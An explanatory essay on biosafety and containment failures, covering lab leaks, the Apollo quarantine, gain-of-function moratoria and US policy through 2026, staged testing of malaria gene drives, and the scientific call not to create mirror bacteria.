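In August 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle leaked from old, damaged drains at Pirbright in southern England and reached nearby farms. A government institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus there, and their waste water ran through the same drains. People at the site had known that the drains were in poor condition but had not settled who should pay for repairs.

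### The Apollo quarantine

Containment can also fail because the people in charge give another goal priority. Before the first Moon landing, biologists could not rule out that lunar soil contained living microbes. NASA agreed to isolate the returning astronauts and their samples for about three weeks, and built a laboratory in Houston for the purpose.

The historian Dagomar Degroot has used NASA's records to show that officials knew its quarantine system was unlikely to contain any lunar microbes. Sealed cabinets and their gloves leaked in tests. Planners originally intended to lift the capsule onto a ship with the crew inside, but decided that this would endanger the astronauts. So on 24 July 1969 the Apollo 11 crew opened the hatch in the Pacific and climbed into a raft, and anything living in the cabin air could have reached the sea. Breaches in the Houston laboratory later exposed about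 two dozen workers to lunar material, and they had to go into quarantine too.

NASA was trying to meet President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing before 1970, and nobody was willing to postpone the flight until the quarantine worked. The Moon turned out to be lifeless, and NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14. Officials had probably been right that the danger was remote, but the quarantine would have given little protection if they had been wrong.

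### Many laboratories and few laboratories

A risk that looks negligible at one laboratory adds up across many. Suppose, with invented figures, that each top-level laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape each year, and that 50 such laboratories operate for ten years. The chance of no escape in those 500 laboratory-years is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

| Laboratories (all figures invented) | Yearly chance of escape at each | Chance of at least one in ten years |
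|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% |

To bring the ten-year chance of an escape down to 5%, 50 laboratories would each have to be about twenty times safer. Closing 48 of them would reduce it slightly further. The calculation assumes that all laboratories are equally safe and their accidents are unrelated, and neither assumption is true. It also takes much more than an escape to cause a pandemic. If one escape in ten spread widely, the ten-year chance of such an escape would be about 10%, compared with 63% for any escape.

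Governments did reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus. Dozens had it in the 1970s. After the Birmingham death, and after smallpox was declared eradicated in 1980, WHO persuaded laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Since the mid-1980s only two places have officially kept the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO inspects both and must approve research on it. Its member states have repeatedly put off destroying the remaining stocks, partly because some scientists want them for testing drugs and vaccines.

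Confining smallpox virus to two official sites works only if everyone knows what they have in storage. In July 2014, staff clearing out a cold store on NIH's Maryland campus found forgotten vials of the virus, and tests showed that some of it was still alive. The danger also no longer depends only on who has a sample, because the two sites can't contain the knowledge of how the virus is built. Its genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a related and much less dangerous virus, from purchased DNA.

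### Two pauses

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability. Most are harmless, but a small share are controversial because they could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. Supporters of these experiments hope to learn which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic and to prepare vaccines.

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, each reported making a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the halt lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013,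 they asked colleagues to hold off in countries that had not yet set conditions for the work, including the United States. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government published new rules a month later.

Like the biologists of 1974, these researchers chose to restrict their own work. But by 2012 the contested experiments had already been done, so the pause could affect only later research.

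The government itself called the next halt, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax, bird flu and the forgotten smallpox vials. On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing money for new studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS (a related coronavirus) deadlier or more contagious among mammals. It also asked researchers to pause such work already under way, whoever funded it. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* notes that the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took just over three years.

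In December 2017 the health department lifted the pause and introduced a stage gate. If a proposed experiment was likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, a panel of officials had to weigh its risks and benefits before the department would fund it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of their article, Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz found the principles reasonable but the review process too weak. Only a few projects ever reached the panel. Some critics wanted an independent agency to decide instead, because the department also paid for the research.

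### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

In 2012 Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the H5N1 work, argued that the benefits of the work outweighed its risks because a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long opposed the research, objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis before the experiments (Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*). He adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic.

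In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that research to make viruses more dangerous would start a pandemic. American level 3 laboratories working with listed pathogens had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% a year. They put the chance that an infected worker would start widespread transmission at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory doing this research for a year would start a pandemic. They then factored in how many people such a pandemic might kill and calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

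Fouchier replied in 2015 that averages from other laboratories did not apply to his. His staff had special training and equipment, were vaccinated against H5N1, and would go into isolation after an accident. He lowered his risk estimate for each safeguard and concluded that his laboratory's work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory is safer than the average, but his figure is hard to believe. Multiplying the effects of the safeguards together is valid only if they fail independently. The student in Singapore did not know that he was handling SARS, so all the precautions that relied on his knowing would have failed at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more plausible, although it is based on four infections, none of which involved an enhanced influenza virus.

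The laboratory risk adds to the natural one, so Fauci's comparison with nature does not settle the matter either. There were four influenza pandemics in the century after 1918, or about 4% a year. If ten laboratories did the work at Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure, they would add about one percentage point a year. To offset that risk, the research would have to prevent a quarter of natural pandemics or do as much good by making them milder. At their lower figure, it would have to prevent one in forty. At Fouchier's estimate, almost any benefit would be enough. Neither side put a comparable figure on the benefits, and Lipsitch has argued that safer experiments could supply much of the same knowledge.

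### From review to prohibition

The COVID-19 pandemic made the argument much more heated, and people still dispute whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory in Wuhan, China. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that combined the review of enhanced pathogens with older rules on research that others could misuse. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not get details of the risky projects.

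The policy never came into force as planned. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH suspended dozens of grants. In July ASM (2025), a society of microbiologists, protested on behalf of 40 organisations that some of these grants supported work long seen as essential to public health.

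The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for research that is meant to make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. It applies to any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus.

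A single independent body reviews research that might fall into the forbidden category and should give its recommendation within 90 days. Applicants must show how they will change their experiments to stay out of that category. If unexpected results put their work in it, they must stop at once and report within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no such concern.

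The 2017 system was a stage gate that a dangerous experiment could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. Reviewers now mainly decide whether a project falls under the ban, and a project that does cannot get funding by improving its containment.

Much depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy, and in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* he praises its case-by-case review of grey areas, because no list can foresee every experiment. ASM objects that the categories are too broad and would hinder the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's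 strategy chief, Allen Segal, says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

In the meantime, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described them as paused in November 2026, and some have been waiting since mid-2025. NIH is also rewriting the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, would extend them from recombinant DNA to all biological hazards and ease the rules for low-risk work.

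Privately funded research is still the main gap in US oversight. No general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, although one programme controls who may possess certain listed pathogens. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with a proposal for any new law it needed. The July 2026 policy leaves the question to a working group. Institutions that take federal money must report dangerous research funded from other sources, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

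The US government can withhold grants from foreign laboratories and urge other governments to stop the research. The 2012 pause applied to Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam because he had signed it. A US funding ban affects a foreign laboratory only if it seeks US funding.

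## Gene drives and testing in phases

Some biologists are designing organisms to spread in the wild, which laboratory containment is normally meant to prevent. They use gene drives, pieces of DNA that pass to more than half of an animal's offspring, and often to nearly all. A drive can become common even if it harms the animals that carry it. The most advanced projects target the mosquitoes that transmit malaria in Africa.

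### How a drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each gene and pass one, at random, to each offspring. If a mosquito with one altered copy mates with a wild mosquito, about half of their offspring inherit the alteration.

A drive changes these odds. Most recent designs use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool made of an enzyme that cuts DNA (usually Cas9) and a guide molecule that directs the enzyme to a particular sequence. Suppose a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent and the ordinary gene from the other. In the cells that produce its eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the ordinary gene, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. The cell then has two copies of the drive, so nearly all the mosquito's offspring inherit it.

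Let *q* be the drive's share of the copies of the gene in a population, and *t* the fraction of a one-copy parent's offspring that inherit the drive from it. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does them no harm, its share in the next generation is *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*t*. Under ordinary inheritance *t* is one half, and the formula gives *q* again, so a rare gene stays rare. If *t* is 1, the share of ordinary copies shrinks from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)² each generation.

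| Generation | Share with ordinary inheritance | Share with a perfect drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |

Real drives usually do some harm to their carriers. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) gives the condition for a rare drive to spread as *f*(1 + *P*) > 1, where *f* is how well carriers reproduce compared with wild animals and *P* is the chance that the cell repairs a cut by copying the drive. If *P* is 0.9, a drive can spread even when its carriers have 40% fewer offspring, because 0.6 × 1.9 is 1.14.

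### From the laboratory to the field

The first edition of WHO's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2014) recommended testing in phases and advised that tests of gene drives begin under physical confinement. The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) adapted these phases to all gene-drive organisms and added a planning phase at the start.

| Phase | Work | Conditions for going further |
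|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Researchers choose goals, safeguards and possible sites | They have set thresholds for success and discussed the safeguards with biosafety committees and regulators |
| 1. Laboratory | Small experiments, then indoor cages | The drive works and stays stable over generations, and researchers have studied how to limit the harm from an escape |
| 2. Confined field tests | Outdoor cages, or a small release somewhere isolated, such as an island | The results hold up in more natural conditions, and regulators and local communities agree |
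| 3. Staged releases | A series of larger releases in the open | Trials show less infection or disease, and national authorities approve wider use |
| 4. Wide use | Disease-control programmes | Monitoring for safety and effectiveness continues |

Researchers are supposed to set the thresholds before they have results to defend. In a hypothetical example from the National Academies, a drive would have to reach more than 95% of the target species and cut the species' numbers by more than 60% within a year. The rate of interbreeding with related local species would also have to be below 1% over ten generations. If a drive misses a threshold, the researchers go back and improve the design.

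### Two tests in cages

In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) describe a drive that targets a gene malaria mosquitoes need to develop as females. Females with two copies of the drive develop partly as males, cannot bite and lay no eggs. Males stay fertile, and females with one copy can still breed, though less well, so the drive can spread before it stops reproduction.

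An earlier drive had failed because some mosquitoes acquired mutations that stopped the enzyme from cutting but left the target gene working. These resistant mosquitoes had more offspring than the rest. The *doublesex* sequence hardly varies in nature, which suggests that most mutations there ruin the gene and so cannot protect the mosquito's descendants.

The team put 300 wild female mosquitoes, 150 wild males and 150 males with one copy of the drive into each of two small cages, so one in eight copies of the gene carried the drive. They chose 650 eggs at random from each generation to start the next. Males passed the drive to 96% of their offspring and females to 99%. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, egg production stopped at generation 12.

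In a small cage, a mosquito hardly has to search for a mate, food or somewhere to lay eggs. Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, tested the same drive in six indoor cages in Terni, Italy, each about the size of a large wardrobe. Lamps imitated dawn and dusk, males could form the swarms in which they mate, and mosquitoes of different ages lived together. Each cage held about 570 adults. The researchers added males with the drive to four cages over a week, bringing its share to 12.5% in two of them and 25% in the other two, and left two cages as controls. All four treated populations died out 245 to 311 days later, while both controls survived. The researchers found no mutation that would have let a mosquito resist the drive and still breed.

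These are strong results for a drive in a cage, but they are weaker evidence about rare events, because the chance of seeing a resistant mutation depends on how many mosquitoes the researchers observe. To use invented figures, if one mosquito in ten million acquired such a mutation, a large cage that received 800 new mosquitoes a week for 40 weeks, or 32,000 in total, would have only a 0.3% chance of containing a mutant. A region with a billion mosquitoes would have about a hundred. Kyrou and colleagues therefore avoid calling their drive resistance-proof. An indoor cage also contains no predators or competing species, so researchers cannot use it to learn what would happen to them if the mosquitoes disappeared.

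### When a field trial is already a release

A mosquito that escaped from the Italian cages would have found no mates, because *Anopheles gambiae*, the species in the experiment, does not live wild in Italy. A field trial in Africa would not have this safeguard, because it has to take place where the species lives.

Noble and colleagues simulated very small releases of a drive that reduced its carriers' reproduction by 10%, and varied how efficiently it copied itself. In a population of 500, releasing ten animals nearly guaranteed that a drive copying itself half the time would become established. By their formula for animals with large broods, the equivalent release would be a few dozen mosquitoes. Resistance eventually stopped the drive from taking over completely, but usually only after it had spread widely. More than half of the population had to be resistant from the start to keep the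 drive's average peak below 10%.

The team then divided the 500 animals among five populations linked by migration. When one animal moved between populations every two generations on average, the same drive almost always reached a second population. Noble and colleagues warned that a field trial on an apparently isolated island could therefore spread the drive across borders.

Their model covers drives that alter a species. A drive that suppresses one, such as the *doublesex* drive, may wipe out the local population before any carriers leave, so its risk of spreading could be lower. But to control malaria over a large area without constant new releases, it has to spread to other populations, so a version that reliably died out on an island would not work on the mainland.

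The second edition of WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) changed the pathway for drives of this kind. Where the target species lives nearby, WHO advises regulators to treat even an outdoor cage as the first stage of a release, because a few escaped mosquitoes might establish the drive. After that, WHO expects a continuous series of expanding releases instead of distinct phases. The strictest decision therefore comes before the drive leaves the indoor laboratory, when the evidence consists of results from indoor cages, surveys of the proposed site and mathematical models.

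Self-spreading gene drives pose a serious problem for staged development. Reviewers at a stage gate can refuse permission for more releases, but the mosquitoes already released may keep spreading the drive.

A second drive might undo some of the damage. Researchers have used a "reversal drive" to restore the original sequence in yeast, and have disabled drives in laboratory fruit flies. But a reversal drive would have to spread through the wild population too, and it would leave the cutting enzyme behind. The National Academies caution that restoring the gene may not restore the ecosystem.

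### Drives that run out

Built-in containment partly avoids the problem. In a split drive, researchers separate the gene for the cutting enzyme from the guide. The part with the guide copies itself only in animals that also carry the enzyme's gene. That gene passes to half the offspring, as genes normally do, so it does not spread by itself, and the drive weakens as the gene becomes rarer. The two parts have a small chance of recombining into a complete drive.

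A daisy-chain drive extends this arrangement. In a chain of three parts, C helps B to spread and B helps A, which carries the desired trait, but nothing helps C. As natural selection removes C, B stops spreading, and then A does too. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, compare the parts to fuel that the drive uses up. A longer chain spreads further before it stops. Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Daisy-chain gene drives*, modelled how resistance, harm to carriers and imperfect cutting affect such a chain when animals migrate between populations. According to WHO, how local a daisy-chain drive would remain depends partly on migration, so field tests would have to confirm its predicted limits.

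*A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler design. Any female that inherits the drive is sterile, so only males pass it on. In a stable population, a male has two surviving offspring on average, one of them a son. If nearly all his offspring inherit the drive, each male carrier has about one son who carries it, so the number of male carriers stays roughly steady instead of growing. Under ordinary inheritance, that number would halve every generation. In the laboratory, repeated releases eliminated caged populations.

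Biological containment interfered little with the recombinant DNA work of the 1970s, because a weakened bacterium could still copy a gene in a flask. It is a greater limitation for gene drives, because they are useful only if they spread. A self-limiting drive needs repeated releases, which require factories, staff and money for as long as the programme lasts. WHO suggests considering a self-limiting drive as an intermediate step before a self-spreading one. A trial of a self-limiting drive could show whether the modified mosquitoes survive and mate well, but not how a drive would behave across a continent or over decades.

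### Testing a change to the atmosphere

A related problem affects some proposals to cool the Earth, in which aircraft would put sulphur compounds into the stratosphere to form fine droplets that reflect sunlight. The climate scientist Alan Robock and three co-authors argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody could test this properly without doing it at full scale.

Engineers could test on a small scale how the first droplets form in a scheme to reflect sunlight from the stratosphere. In continuous use, however, some of the new material would make existing droplets grow. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner, so their size determines how much material the scheme needs. Testing this growth would require an existing cloud of droplets, which winds would spread far beyond any test area.

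The other reason is that weather would hide the effect of a small test. Suppose the world's average temperature varies randomly by about 0.1°C from year to year, and researchers need an effect twice as large as the remaining uncertainty. Averaging over *n* years divides the random variation by √*n*, so they could detect a cooling of 0.2°C in one year but would need a hundred years to detect 0.02°C. A cooling large enough to measure within a decade might also change rainfall and harm crops. These figures are simplified. Researchers could also learn something from smaller experiments and from volcanic eruptions, which put similar droplets into the stratosphere.

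A gene drive released in a small test may spread, whereas a small test of aerosols stays small but reveals too little. Aerosols are easier to reverse in one respect, since the droplets fall out of the air within a year or two. But if people stopped after using them for decades, the warming they had masked would return quickly.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, planned to test sterile males first, then males that father mostly sons, and only then a gene drive. It began work in Burkina Faso in 2012, and in July 2019 it released genetically modified sterile males in the village of Bana. These mosquitoes had no drive and could not leave descendants. The team reported in *Nature Communications* in 2022 that the modified males died sooner and travelled less than their unmodified brothers, a kind of weakness that a small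 release can reveal safely.

In August 2025 the government stopped the project. Al Jazeera reported in Arabic that officials had sealed the containers of modified mosquitoes on 18 August and would destroy the samples. Adegoke (2025) reports in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub* that the closure followed a campaign by activists who called the work a threat to the country's control over its own health policy. Burkina Faso's military government had already broken with France and moved closer to Russia. It gave no clear reason at first, but later cited biosafety risks, limited results and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria replied that it had followed national law throughout.

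It is hard to tell how much this decision was about safety and how much it was about politics. The government could still stop the work because the researchers had not released a drive. If it had changed its mind a few years after a release, closing the laboratory would not have removed the drive from the countryside.

Neighbouring countries have less control, because a drive could spread across their borders without permission. One government's approval might therefore decide the matter for a whole region. This risks the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful act becomes more likely when many actors could each carry it out, because only one of them needs to misjudge it.

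International bodies have set only loose limits. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that governments should consider a release only after assessing the particular case and putting safeguards in place, and with the consent of affected communities where appropriate. The convention's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024) concerns additional voluntary guidance on mosquitoes that carry gene drives. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy of judging such uses case by case. Its votes do not bind governments.

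The research continues elsewhere. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that in December 2025 Target Malaria's scientists published work on a drive that also makes most offspring male, and that it eliminated caged populations. Scientists in Tanzania have made mosquitoes that block local malaria parasites. Researchers in Uganda are using contained conditions to study a mostly male strain that has no drive. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026) reports that nobody has yet released a drive in the wild, and that Target Malaria hopes to start field trials by 2030.

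Many African scientists and officials want their own countries to run gene drive research and own its data, which is reasonable because their citizens would live with the results. That goal conflicts with the advice of Noble and colleagues that laboratories consider not building self-spreading drives where the target species lives.

### The cost of waiting

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa, and mosquitoes are becoming resistant to current insecticides. WHO therefore asks regulators to weigh the risks of a trial against those of doing nothing. It cites a proposed standard that would require good reason to expect that the first field test of a drive will cause no more harm to people than wild mosquitoes do, and no more harm to the ecosystem than other methods of mosquito control.

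Only the deaths that a drive would have prevented count against delay. If a working drive would cut malaria deaths by a fifth, a year's delay would result in about 122,000 more deaths. If the drive had only an even chance of working in the field, the expected number would be half that. Both assumptions are invented, but even much lower ones would leave a death toll that regulators could not dismiss.

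Other measures can reduce malaria deaths while gene drives are being tested. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that recorded malaria deaths in the country fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, from about 3,500 to just under 2,000. The country distributed around 15 million bed nets in 2025 and expanded vaccination. The fall did not depend on a gene drive, though many deaths probably go unrecorded and the improvement may not last.

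Rushing gene drives could also delay their use. Noble and colleagues fear that an unauthorised spread would turn the public against the technology, even if it did no ecological damage. Suppose that skipping a test saves two years but adds a 10% chance of an accident that leads to a thirty-year ban. The expected loss is three years, more than the two saved. If the chance were 5%, the expected loss would be a year and a half, and skipping the test would be better if only time mattered.

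## Mirror bacteria and the call not to create them

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even inside a laboratory. Scientists who work on gene drives, by contrast, disagree about when to let them out of the laboratory. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, but some of the 38 had spent years working towards them.

### What a mirror organism would be

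Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each molecule. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Molecules have to fit together to work, and a mirror-image molecule often doesn't fit where the original would. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose, but their bodies can't use it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

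In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once in existing life, so people would have to build one.

Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system mostly doesn't respond to them. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Unlike such a drug, a bacterium with the same properties could copy itself.

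### What the scientists feared

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, which identifies germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to recognise an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria that entered this way might survive and multiply in many kinds of animal. Plants seem to have similar weaknesses.

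Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators limit bacterial populations. The viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It would have less food than its rivals because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it, but it could use some nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

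A 299-page technical report published with the paper covers whether anyone could make mirror bacteria, how they might affect people, animals, plants and ecosystems, and how people could respond. Hanks quotes its finding that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of averting large and irreversible harm. The report uses cautious language about what nobody has observed. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear in the report hundreds of times.

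Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 leaned towards "at least decades" but could not rule out a breakthrough.

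Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living bacterium from non-living parts, which is one obstacle to making a mirror bacterium. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota came closer with SpudCell, an assembly of non-living chemicals that copied its own genes, grew and divided for a few generations. It has normal handedness and is not alive in the usual sense. The Straits Times also cites a warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that a sufficiently powerful AI model could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

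### Stopping before the organism exists

Drexler proposed building dangerous replicators in sealed laboratories, then using them to develop a defence. Adamala and colleagues reject this sequence for mirror bacteria because they do not trust containment to hold and do not expect an adequate defence.

Physical containment sometimes fails even in the strictest laboratories, as the SARS escapes showed. Evolution or human error might also defeat built-in containment. Combining several built-in safeguards would make escape less likely but still possible.

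Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent. In Think Global Health, two of the paper's co-authors distinguish between a safe bacterium and a secure one. Careful scientists might make one that could not survive outside their laboratory. Once it existed, though, other people could remove its safeguards with far less effort than it took to create, or repeat the work without adding safeguards. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across the world's forests and oceans.

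Adamala and colleagues therefore want the stage gate to come before the first mirror organism. They would allow research on protection only if it required neither mirror bacteria nor their key precursors. For example, scientists could study how the immune system reacts to single mirror molecules, or develop ways to detect mirror life, which current biological surveillance would miss. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield describes a detection method proposed by researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham. A fluorescent probe added to a sample gives off light that twists one way or the other depending on the handedness of the molecules around it. The researchers have not tested the method yet, but they can start testing it on ordinary cells.

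Stopping this early rules out the experiment that would settle how dangerous mirror bacteria are. In the 1970s, NIH could test whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus infected mice, but a comparable test here would require creating a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues say they would change their minds if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger, but they do not specify what evidence would be enough. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the bioethicist Alta Charo described a moratorium without criteria for ending it as a veiled prohibition.

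A prohibition may still be reasonable if little is lost by it. The main practical use suggested for mirror bacteria is making mirror drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that better chemical methods could supply enough of these drugs without the bacteria. The British experts were less confident, because chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in quantity. Even so, slower or more expensive drug production is a small loss compared with the harm the scientists fear, so even a low probability of that harm would justify banning the organism. The case for banning the steps that lead to it is weaker, because many of them have benefits of their own.

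### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues recommend forbidding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, and would consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, and want most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

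A ban based on goals does little harm to other research, but it has the weakness that the American consultants saw in atomic inspection in 1946. Two laboratories may do the same experiment, one to make drugs and the other to make a mirror bacterium, so an inspector would have to judge their intentions. A ban on making a complete mirror genome is easier to check, but it applies only late in the process.

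Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, complain that the *Science* paper includes too little about the steps leading to mirror bacteria. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also signed the *Science* paper. The five warn that one reader might think it allows everything short of the last, nearly trivial step, while another might think it forbids any work that could someday help create mirror bacteria, including much of biochemistry. They propose barriers where scientists would stop and society would decide whether to continue. A good barrier can't be crossed without noticing and marks a difference people care about. They offer five candidates without choosing among them.

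| Work would stop before anyone made | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | Blocks research on how cells make proteins and on better protein drugs |
| A mirror ribosome | Gives up a promising way to make mirror drugs |
| A membrane enclosing mirror machinery | Scientists and companies may have invested too much by then to stop |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce | Few scientists would do the earlier work if they could not finish it |
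| A mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Depends on built-in containment |

The mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, has attracted the most support as the place to stop. Evans and colleagues suggest that building one could be the forbidden step for now, and WHO reports that some scientists already consider it a red line. The restriction would affect current work. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China is trying to build one and sees uses for mirror biology in drug discovery and possibly in breaking down plastics. Zhu also warns that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become lasting pollutants.

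The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA instead. Drug researchers could still make the short strands they need, but nobody could make a whole genome. The limit would obstruct plans to store data in long strands of mirror DNA, which lasts longer than natural DNA.

Evans and colleagues take their model from gene editing, where scientists may change the cells of a living patient but may not make changes that descendants inherit. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, broke this barrier in 2018 by implanting gene-edited embryos in women, though Evans and colleagues say it has held for 50 years. The norm survived and the direct harm was confined to a few people, but a single violation involving mirror bacteria might be irreversible.

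In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist argues that planning points at which to pause research and think is not enough. In this view, people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the long and expensive basic research themselves, so the way to stop them is to avoid doing it for them. Suppose a mirror bacterium would cost $500 million to develop, and reputable laboratories published nine-tenths of the work while pursuing other aims (a share invented for illustration). A hostile group would then need only $50 million. The scientist would keep legitimate research well away from creating mirror bacteria, even if some useful work were lost.

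This is a strong argument for stopping before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, but it is harder to apply to ordinary synthetic cells. SpudCell also brings mirror bacteria closer, but a ban on such work would hold back biology far more than a ban on mirror ribosomes, and it would have to cover many more laboratories. The Straits Times suggests increasing scrutiny as researchers begin to combine the necessary capabilities, instead of relying on a single cutoff. That would restrict less research, though reviewers would have to notice in time that separate projects were converging.

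### Meetings, money and rules

In 2025, two Think Global Health writers knew of no scientist still aiming to create mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed at the Institut Pasteur in June and in Manchester in September. *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) records the first, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) previewed the second.

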